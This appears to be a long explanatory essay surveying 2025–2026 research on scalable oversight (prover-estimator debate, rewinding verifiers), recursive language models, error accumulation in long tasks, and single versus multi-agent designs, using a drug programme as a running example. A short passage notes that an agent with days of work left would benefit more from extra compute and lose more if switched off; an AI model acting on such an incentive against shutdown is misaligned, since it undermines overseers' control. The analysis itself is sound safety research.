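*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that the opponent find the mistake. One system, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person judges the final subclaim. The prover's reward grows with the size of the errors it correctly identifies.

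In the prime number example, the estimator can judge that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, with a 10% chance for each. It can therefore reject the conclusion outright while giving each subclaim a probability of 90%. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably choose a true subclaim, for which the estimate was only ten percentage points too low. If the prover splits that subclaim's range into ten again, the new estimates will be only about one point too low, so it gains very little from the confusion.

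Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is always an estimator, using about as much computing as the prover, that limits a dishonest prover's gains in this way on average over the questions. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a stable way to split the problem and can answer every subclaim that comes up. A split is stable if small doubts about the subclaims cause only small doubt about the conclusion.

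Their example of a stable argument is that a drug works because two thirds of studies have found it effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong. If each of them has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4%, however the errors are related. By contrast, a conclusion that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true could be certain to be false even if each subclaim has only a 1% chance of error, because the errors could be related so that exactly one subclaim is always wrong.

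Each step must also have few subclaims, because the amount of computing that the proof allows the estimator grows more than eightfold with each added subclaim. When no stable split exists, the prover loses even if it is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety. Their original definition of stability contained a mistake that invalidated the main theorem, and a July 2026 revision corrects it.

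A drug programme contains both kinds of argument. The evidence that a protein matters may come from many studies that support one another, but the plan succeeds only if the molecule also reaches the protein, works there and does not poison the patient. A serious mistake about any of these is enough to ruin the plan.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) relies on a similar kind of robustness but doesn't need a truthful debater. A verifier questions a single AI system and restores it to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. The verifier then spot-checks the judgements on which the result depends. If errors in 1% of those judgements wouldn't change the right result, a wrong result means that more than 1% are false, and 300 random checks would find a false one at least 95% of the time.

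In a small test with an image classifier, the verifier needed only about 76 checks, even for a computation that used 67 million of the classifier's judgements. The method can't help with the prime number example, where one false claim among a million changes the result.

### Models that call themselves

Language models can now read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need a tree of summaries to do it. But they still have a limit on input length, and their answers often get worse well before the input reaches it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses this by keeping the input out of the model's context. The model sees only the text's length and its opening. It then writes short programs that search the text, cut it into pieces, send questions about the pieces to other runs of a language model, and store and combine the answers.

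In the main tests, GPT-5 directed the work and a smaller version of GPT-5 answered the questions. The table gives scores out of 100. The last column gives the scores when the called models could divide their own pieces further, to a depth of three levels of calls.

| Task | GPT-5 in a single pass | Programs but no calls | One level of calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large body of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
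| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classifying nearly every line and combining the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Finding pairs of lines that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The research documents and some of the codebases were far too long for GPT-5's context, so the single pass had little chance on the research questions. On both the research and code tasks, most of the improvement came from being able to search the text with programs. A coding agent that kept the text in a file did slightly better on both than one level of calls.

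The other two tasks are better evidence about decomposition because their inputs fitted in GPT-5's context. Answering required a judgement about nearly every line, but each judgement could be made separately. Once the called models had classified the lines, ordinary code could count or compare them. The task with the 40 animal reports has the same structure. Model calls helped a great deal on these two tasks.

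Dividing the task further did not always help. When Qwen3-Coder, a large open model, managed the task, the score for classifying lines fell from 48 with one level of calls to 32 with up to three levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in the programs the model wrote, which the extra levels of calls passed further down.

The experiments also included problems that fit easily in the context window but require long reasoning through interdependent parts. These runs used GPT-5.2, and some added hints about how to divide the problems.

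| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | With recursive calls | With calls and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

Without the hints, recursion made GPT-5.2 much worse at mathematics and computer science. With them, the same model using the same tools did better than it had without recursion. The problems could evidently be divided, but GPT-5.2 often failed to find a good way to divide them. When given the hints, it mapped how the parts depended on one another and worked through them in order.

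Later work extends recursion from long inputs to the model's own reasoning. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a model that can pause, send a question to a fresh context, and continue with only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) examines how models learn to do this. The fresh context contains the question but not the reasoning that led to it, so the question has to include everything needed to answer it, as in factored cognition.

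### Roles that people define in advance

Of these experiments, the book summaries come closest to a system whose modules people design in advance. Every run had the same job, and a fixed rule determined what it would read. Moving the boundaries between passages changed the final summaries significantly, even with the same book and model. Wu and colleagues suggested that a learned way of dividing the book might do better, but doubted it would solve every problem.

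Recursive language models choose how to divide a task after inspecting the input, and can try again if the first attempt goes badly. Each run they call is bounded in Drexler's sense, but only its role is narrow, since the model running it is general. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to work recursively, they focused on teaching it to direct the calls, because answering them takes roughly the same skills as general reasoning. Their results therefore support giving general models small, separate tasks, but provide little evidence about models that can do only one thing.

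The results with hints are more encouraging for human design. Ngo expected people to be poor at specifying the internal structure of an AI system, but in these tests the model did better with human advice about structure than by itself. The advice described a method, however, and the model still had to work out new subtasks for each problem. A drug company could likewise tell a coordinator to list the decisions it faces and note which depend on which. This would give the company much less control than deciding in advance that one module will always choose the protein and another will always design the molecule.

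## Long chains of steps and the accumulation of errors

Even the longest chain in the programming relay was short compared with a drug programme, which takes many thousands of steps. A system that rarely makes a mistake will probably still make at least one over that many steps.

Suppose a task has *s* steps, a system gets each one right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, the probabilities multiply, so the system gets every step right with probability *p^s*. At 99.9% per step, it completes ten steps 99% of the time, 1,000 steps about 37% of the time, and 10,000 steps about once in 22,000 attempts.

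The same formula gives the longest task a system can complete at a chosen success rate. For a 50% success rate, the length is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Steps completed with 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this compounding also works in a model's favour, so progress that looks slow on short tests may be fast on long tasks. A model whose accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it can now do tasks ten times as long.

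Splitting a task does not by itself change this calculation. A thousand modules that do one step each have a thousand chances to fail, just like one agent that does all thousand steps. Splitting helps if it makes each step more reliable, or if it lets someone catch a mistake before later steps build on it, much as Hora's subassemblies limited how much work he lost to a phone call.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

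Real tasks rarely come in equal steps, so researchers often measure tasks by how long they take people. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done. It then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). An agent might have the same risk of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task. Its time horizon would then be a half-life. An agent with a horizon of one day would have a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

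If an agent's risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR had estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that the agents of the time recovered poorly from mistakes. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

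Ord dropped the assumption of a constant risk of failure in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ). The risk is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37.

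Whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls as it works through a task matters for modules. If the risk falls, a company that brings in a fresh subagent every hour will always be relying on one in its riskiest period. If the risk rises, each fresh start is an advantage.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves cannot show which of these is true. For example, an agent might face equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a constant 10% chance for a hard one. It would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. Someone who saw only these averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable after the first hour, because a constant risk would seem to imply 25% at two hours. The average falls slowly because nearly all the successes come from easy tasks.

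Running each task twice helps separate the two explanations. In this example, the agent succeeds twice at the same one-hour task 41% of the time, as often as it completes a two-hour task. The two rates match whenever the risk within each task is constant and tasks of different lengths have the same mix of difficulty. If the risk rises during a task, the agent completes a two-hour task less often than it succeeds twice at a one-hour task.

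Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records. The median leading model succeeded twice at a task about as often as it completed a single task 1.3 or 1.4 times as long, depending on the dataset. This suggests a rising risk, and no model showed a clearly falling risk. But the result depends on assumptions that cannot be confirmed from the data. In the newer dataset, the evidence for a rising risk is no longer clear when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people doing.

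The risk could also rise simply because a task that takes a person two hours is more than twice as hard for an AI agent as one that takes an hour. Fresh subagents can help if the cause is mistakes that build up during the work, but they don't change how hard the task is.

### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

An experiment can avoid this ambiguity by lengthening a task without making its steps harder. Sinha and colleagues did this and also separated planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out).

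Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no knowledge beyond the list, and it did not have to plan because the words it was given determined each step.

All but the two smallest of the seven models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Either the growing context made the work harder, or the models' earlier mistakes led to new ones.

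Sinha and colleagues tested both explanations by rewriting the record of earlier turns. When they made every earlier answer correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They argue that language models learn to produce likely text, and that the likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models were no less affected by earlier mistakes.

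A module that starts each step with a fresh context avoids both problems. By late 2025, Sinha and colleagues had found another remedy for the second. Earlier mistakes did not lead to more mistakes in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

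### A million steps without a mistake

The most striking evidence for very small modules comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so eight discs take 255 moves and 20 discs take 1,048,575. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) reports that Apple researchers had found that leading reasoning models failed completely beyond about eight discs.

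*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disc puzzle without a wrong move. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does no extended reasoning.

MAKER assigns each subagent one move. The subagent's context contains the rules, a strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, but no earlier history. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disc, the strategy is to move that disc one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it is to make the only legal move of another disc. The subagent returns its move and the resulting position, and the next subagent starts from there.

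Several subagents work on the same move independently, and an ordinary program counts their answers. It accepts an answer once that answer has *k* more votes than any other. Before counting, it discards answers that are in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these often come from a subagent whose reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate was usually around 1 in 1,000, but rose to about 1 in 10 for answers longer than about 700 tokens. In one long answer, the subagent treated disc 2 as movable while disc 1 was on top of it, so it found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one. It then went back and forth until it ran out of space.

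The effect of voting is easy to calculate if there is only one wrong answer in the running. Suppose the right answer wins by *n* + *k* votes to *n*. Any particular sequence of votes that produces this result has probability p^(n+k) × (1−p)^n. If you reverse every vote, you get a sequence in which the wrong answer wins by the same margin, with probability p^n × (1−p)^(n+k). The first sequence is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever *n* is. So the probability that the right answer wins is

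1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 steps. A run of just over a million steps then averages about one mistake and has none about 34% of the time. With *k* = 4, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million steps, and the run succeeds about 99% of the time. The average number of votes per step rises only from 3.1 to 4.1.

The next table shows the lead that gives the 20-disc puzzle at least a 95% chance of success.

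| Accuracy of one answer | Lead required | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Voting lowers accuracy when the right answer is less likely than the wrong one. If each vote is right 40% of the time and voting stops once one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins only 23% of the time.

Meyerson and colleagues required an answer to lead by three votes, which meant more than three million calls to the model. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a run without voting would have contained about a thousand mistakes. They chose gpt-4.1-mini after testing several models on a sample of moves and projecting the cost of a full run. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer mistakes, but using gpt-4.1-mini saved them thousands of dollars.

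The formula assumes that subagents make mistakes independently. In an early test on 10,000 moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. In the full run, however, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The wrong answers there came from subagents that had read the list of discs on a peg from the wrong end, so they took the largest disc for the top one. If most subagents had made the same mistake, MAKER would have accepted their answer. Throwing out badly formatted answers instead of repairing them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

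### How small the pieces have to be

MAKER's designers also worked out what would happen if each subagent made *m* moves instead of one. The voters would then have to agree on whole sequences. A sequence is correct only if every move in it is correct, so correct votes become rarer as sequences get longer, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to 1/p^(m−1).

For the 20-disc puzzle with 99% accuracy per move, Meyerson and colleagues' formulas imply that giving each subagent 100 moves about doubles the total cost. With 500 moves each, the cost is more than 100 times as high, and with 1,000 it is about 17,000 times as high. They concluded that tasks on this scale are feasible only with extreme decomposition.

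But with a more accurate model, one that gets 99.99% of moves right, the same formulas give an increase in cost of only about 10% when each subagent makes 1,000 moves. The increase stays small as long as a subagent will probably finish its piece without a mistake, so the best module size grows as models improve. This assumes that accuracy doesn't fall over a longer piece, which was false for the weaker models that Sinha and colleagues tested.

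### What the puzzle supplied

MAKER tests execution but not planning. Cognizant, whose AI lab built the system with researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". MAKER's designers knew in advance what counted as a step, and they supplied a strategy that is certain to work. Each subagent needed only a short list of the discs' current positions, because how the discs got there has no bearing on the next move. The right answer was also the most likely one at every step, and the program could count votes because right answers always matched exactly.

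The drug programme's choice of protein meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody can list the steps in advance or supply a strategy that is certain to work. A description of the current molecule leaves out why the chemists rejected the previous ones, which may matter a great deal when a test finds toxicity. Two good proposals will rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but that model would make mistakes too.

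Some office work comes much closer. Processing tax returns, deciding benefit claims under fixed rules and transferring records between formats all follow known procedures. When the rules are exact, though, an ordinary program is cheaper and more reliable than a million calls to a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that this is also true of the Tower of Hanoi, which they chose only as a test of reliability.

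MAKER's method should therefore be most useful where the procedure is fixed but the steps require understanding language. One example from the drug programme is sorting doctors' free-text reports of side effects into standard categories. Each report is short, the permitted answers are known, and a careful reader usually picks the right one. But these reports don't form a chain, so misclassifying one doesn't affect the others, and the company can tolerate a few errors that would have ruined the puzzle.

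Meyerson and colleagues made a first attempt at letting the system find its own steps, rather than fixing them beforehand, in a small experiment on multiplication. Some subagents proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others voted on the proposals. Further subagents solved the pieces and combined the results, also using voting. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, better than a single agent using the same model. Multiplication is a favourable case, however, because schoolchildren already learn a reliable way to divide it up.

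Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that the boundaries between steps in real work are irregular and that a system has to infer them. They also criticise MAKER for relying on brute-force repetition and for learning nothing from experience. Their alternative uses a grid of 4,096 small agents that refer uncertain cases to a larger model. They too tested it on the Tower of Hanoi, but they assigned each move of the solution to a place on the grid in advance, so the test does not show whether their system can infer irregular boundaries.

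### Agents that work alone for a day

Meyerson and colleagues saw extreme decomposition as a way to do long tasks without waiting for better models. A year later, better models were available. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

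If each minute of human work is one step and the risk is constant, a 59-minute horizon means one fatal mistake in about 85 steps, and a 27-hour horizon means one in about 2,300. An agent can reach the longer horizon by making fewer mistakes or by fixing more of them, for example by running its program, reading the error message and trying again. The formula *p^s* doesn't account for repairs. MAKER needs voting because it can't undo a wrong move once it has accepted it, but a software agent often can.

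A task's length alone does not make tiny modules necessary. A single agent can now complete many tasks that take a skilled person several working days, without anyone first dividing them into steps and writing a strategy.

However, these horizons are the task lengths at which an agent fails half the time. If the risk of failure is constant, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete tasks of just under nine hours 80% of the time, and tasks of about 23 minutes 99% of the time. With the value of 0.6 that Ord took from the newer analysis, the task length for 99% success drops to about a minute and a half. Ord considers such estimates deeply uncertain because METR's data contain too little information about very high success rates. If the constant-risk model is right and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, agents will complete 27-hour tasks 99% of the time in about 22 months.

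A company that needs more than 50% reliability today could run the whole agent several times and keep a result that passes its checks. Seven runs would give a 99% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but attempts at the same task are far from independent. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which a model's runs on a METR task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs. An agent often either can do a task or can't, and repetition helps only with occasional slips. Voting has the same limit. MAKER did well because gpt-4.1-mini could make every move and slipped only occasionally.

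METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Ord noted that the original tasks could all be scored automatically and involved no other agents. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026). The November update added tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

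Internal figures from OpenAI suggest much shorter horizons for everyday research. Its *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. In October 2026, they succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success rates also varied greatly by kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Still, agents were improving quickly on this work too, as OpenAI's figure for two-to-four-hour tasks had been only 23% in March.

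The best module size for the drug company now depends on the work. When the company needs almost perfect results from a fixed procedure, it can use many small subagents and compare their answers. When the steps depend on one another and an agent can test its own work, the company can assign the agent several days of work at once and place its checks between these larger pieces. This makes Drexler's proposal easier to carry out, because decisions that nobody can separate may fit inside one module.

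Larger modules also weaken part of his safety argument, which relies on tasks ending before extra resources could help. An agent with several days of work left would benefit more from extra computing power and would be set back more by being switched off halfway.

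## What happens when interdependent work is split among agents

A company can also split interdependent decisions among several subagents and rely on messages to coordinate them. Since late 2025, researchers have measured the drawbacks of this approach by giving the same tasks to one agent and to teams of agents.

### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of a model, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and a way of organising the work. It used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every design had the same instructions and tools and a matched computing budget, so that a team could not score higher merely by doing more work.

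The single agent did each task in one context. In an independent team, three agents worked without contact, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In a decentralised team, three agents discussed the task over several rounds. In a centralised team, a coordinator divided the task among three subagents and checked what they returned. A hybrid team added some direct messages between subagents to the centralised design.

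The table compares the best and worst teams with the single agent, averaged over the models. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
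| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Over all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis divides easily because the subagents don't have to wait for each other. One can read news and regulatory announcements, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on its operations. A single agent went through the sources one after another and covered too few of them. The drug company's 40 animal reports can be divided the same way.

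In the Minecraft tasks, an agent has to make an object from the materials it has, and each action changes what it can do next. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six pieces of diorite into a grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one subagent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The first two subagents contributed nothing, because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

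Coordination also took extra turns, which left fewer tokens for each one. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues call the extra turns coordination overhead, which was 285% of the single agent's turn count for centralised teams and 515% for hybrid ones. They report an average of 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task for every design. Spread evenly, that is about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent, 170 for the centralised team and 110 for the hybrid.

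The diorite wall illustrates bad division as much as an indivisible task. A sensible coordinator would have given the whole job to one subagent, and "make a diorite wall" is a bounded task by Drexler's definition. The Minecraft losses are therefore evidence against very small modules, and would count against bounded modules in general only if the smallest sensible piece were itself an open-ended project.

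### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues looked for a pattern across the benchmarks with a regression, a formula fitted to predict success rates from properties of the model, the task and the team. In their formula, the effect of adding agents depends on how well a single agent already does:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × *b*

Here *b* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero when *b* is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, the formula predicts that more agents will make the results worse.

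Something like this is to be expected, because if a single agent solves 80% of the tasks, a team can gain at most the other 20%, but coordination errors can occur on any of them. Some later results also fit. On web searches, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone, and the best team raised this rate by 6.7%. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 36% and 34% of the time alone, and their best teams raised these rates by about 40%. On the software and command-line benchmarks, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases.

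The statistics behind the threshold are weaker than this record suggests. The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, and when Kim and colleagues accounted for that, the −0.236 term was no longer significant. The separate, positive effect of the single agent's success rate remained significant, but it means only that teams tend to do better on tasks that single agents also do well on.

The threshold also can't replace knowledge of the task. Single agents had almost the same success rate in financial analysis and on command-line tasks, both well below 45%. Yet a centralised team did 80.8% better than a single agent in financial analysis and 19.2% worse on command-line tasks. The 2026 journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

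### Mistakes that nobody checks

If one subagent misreads a company's revenue, a coordinator that compares its report with the others may catch the mistake. In an independent team, nothing compares the three outputs, so the mistake passes into the final answer. For the same reason, the team lacks the voting that made MAKER reliable.

Kim and colleagues used the records of the runs to estimate how far errors spread. With a single agent set at 1, they estimated error amplification at 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams.

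These figures estimate how much extra work the errors caused, based on the tokens in each record. They do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. In the final results, independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks and single agents failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed 53.7%, so central checking brought a team back to about the level of one agent. Error amplification by itself did not predict success once the regression included the other coordination measures.

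Central checking reduced some kinds of mistake. Centralised teams overlooked information established earlier at a rate of 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Ngo expected modules to lose information when they pass work on, but a single agent can also lose track of what is in its own context. Adding more channels led to more misunderstood messages and clashes over who did what, which occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

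### What the regression leaves unexplained

Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted the regression to four fifths of the results and used it to predict the rest. The predictions accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rates (a cross-validated R-squared of 0.373). The other 63% came from chance or from things the regression doesn't capture.

A simpler formula using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. The other terms, including overhead, messages and error amplification, added just 0.013.

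The full formula was better at ranking designs than at predicting success rates. It identified the best design in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a formula based only on the model's ability. But those cases came from the same six benchmarks, and the formula predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark excluded from its data. For the three newer models on web searches, it always ranked the hybrid team first, but another team always performed better.

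None of its terms measures how far a task can be divided. Kim and colleagues judged that from the records, after they knew which tasks teams did well on. They also gave each benchmark a complexity score, which partly reflects how much performance teams lost on it. Even so, financial analysis and the Minecraft tasks received nearly the same score (0.407 and 0.419), although their results were at opposite extremes. To explain such results by decomposability, researchers would need to measure it independently of how well teams did.

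### Bridges in a dependency graph

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a dependency graph for a single run of an agent. Each point in the graph is a step of the run, made up of what the agent observes and what it then does. An arrow leads from an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action significantly worse. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal would split the graph into two unconnected parts.

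Suppose an agent spends five steps working out what dose of a drug patients will need and five more designing a trial. If step 6 uses the dose from step 5, and this is the only direct dependency between the two halves, the arrow from step 5 to step 6 is a bridge. Now suppose step 8 also depends on a side effect the agent noticed in step 2. Neither arrow is then a bridge, because removing one leaves the halves connected by the other. The definition is strict, because a second short fact passed between the halves rules out a division that might still be worthwhile.

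Splitting a run at a bridge reduces how much the agents have to read. Without any shortening, an agent has its whole history in its context at every step. If each step adds one unit to the history, the first step reads nothing, the second reads one unit, and the tenth reads nine. The total for ten steps is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45

If two subagents do five steps each, each reads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of its own history. The second subagent also needs the result of step 5 in its context for all five of its steps, which adds 5. The total is

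10 + 10 + 5 = 25

Each additional first-half result that the second subagent needed at the start would add another 5. If it needed all five, the total would return to 45 and the split would save nothing.

Splitting saves more on longer runs. A run of 100 steps takes 4,950 units undivided, but 540 when split into ten pieces of ten steps, if a single bridge joins each piece to the next.

Yuan and colleagues prove that splitting at a bridge never increases this cost. Their formula leaves out both the instructions that each subagent needs and methods for compressing a single agent's history. The proof also assumes that someone already knows the complete run.

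### Cutting before the run is known

A coordinator has to divide the work in advance, but the steps and their dependencies appear only as the work proceeds. In a drug programme, a late toxicity result can reveal a dependency that nobody foresaw.

Yuan and colleagues built SAIGE to predict bridges during a run. At each step, the system estimates which later steps will depend on the current one. If only one later step will, and the link to it looks like a bridge, SAIGE hands the work beyond that link to a subagent and waits for the result. Agents look up one another's results only when they need them.

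The researchers compared SAIGE with a single agent and three earlier team systems on four benchmarks, which cover command-line tasks, writing whole software libraries from a description, research reports, and everyday tasks. No system could use more than four agents, and subagents could not create subagents of their own. All scores are out of 100.

| Tasks | Model | Single agent | Earlier team systems | SAIGE |
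|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Command line | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 69.1–73.1 | 75.1 |
| Software libraries | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| Software libraries | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 45.4–52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Research reports | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 50.9–54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |
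| Everyday tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 62.8–67.2 | 74.4 |

With both models, every earlier team system did worse than the single agent on the two coding benchmarks, while SAIGE came close to it. On research and everyday tasks, SAIGE did best, and two of the three earlier systems also beat the single agent. The third, which had the most elaborate way of combining agents' answers, usually did worse than the single agent.

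The actual token savings were far smaller than in the ten-step example. With DeepSeek, SAIGE read only about 2% fewer tokens than the single agent on research and everyday tasks, and it wrote nearly three times as many on the research tasks. The benefit seems to have come from agents working better in shorter contexts. In the low-scoring runs that Yuan and colleagues examined, single agents on these tasks often stopped before finishing, apparently because they had lost track of the work.

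On coding tasks, teams were more likely to get stuck in a loop. One task was to compile the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. The right compiler settings depended on how the simulator laid out its memory, but the team divided the work without accounting for that dependency. The compiling agent kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while the testing agent kept asking for new versions. Neither had the information needed to end the loop, and neither could tell from their messages that it was missing.

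Yuan and colleagues marked the true bridges after each run on the everyday tasks and compared them with the bridges each system had predicted. With DeepSeek, SAIGE had an F1 score of 0.66, about the same as the best earlier system. The F1 score combines precision (the share of predicted bridges that were real) with recall (the share of real bridges that the system predicted). A system would score 0.66 if about a third of its predicted bridges were wrong and it missed about a third of the real ones.

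Splitting a task between steps that depend on each other seems to do more harm than missing a valid split, which leaves a module larger than it needs to be. Precision in identifying where to split correlated more strongly than recall with the score a run achieved for the tokens it used.

Deciding how to divide the work during the run also helped. When Yuan and colleagues fixed the whole division beforehand, the score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 to 68.9. The score on research reports, which are more alike, fell by only 0.3 points. Designers can therefore define modules in advance with little loss when the work follows a regular pattern.

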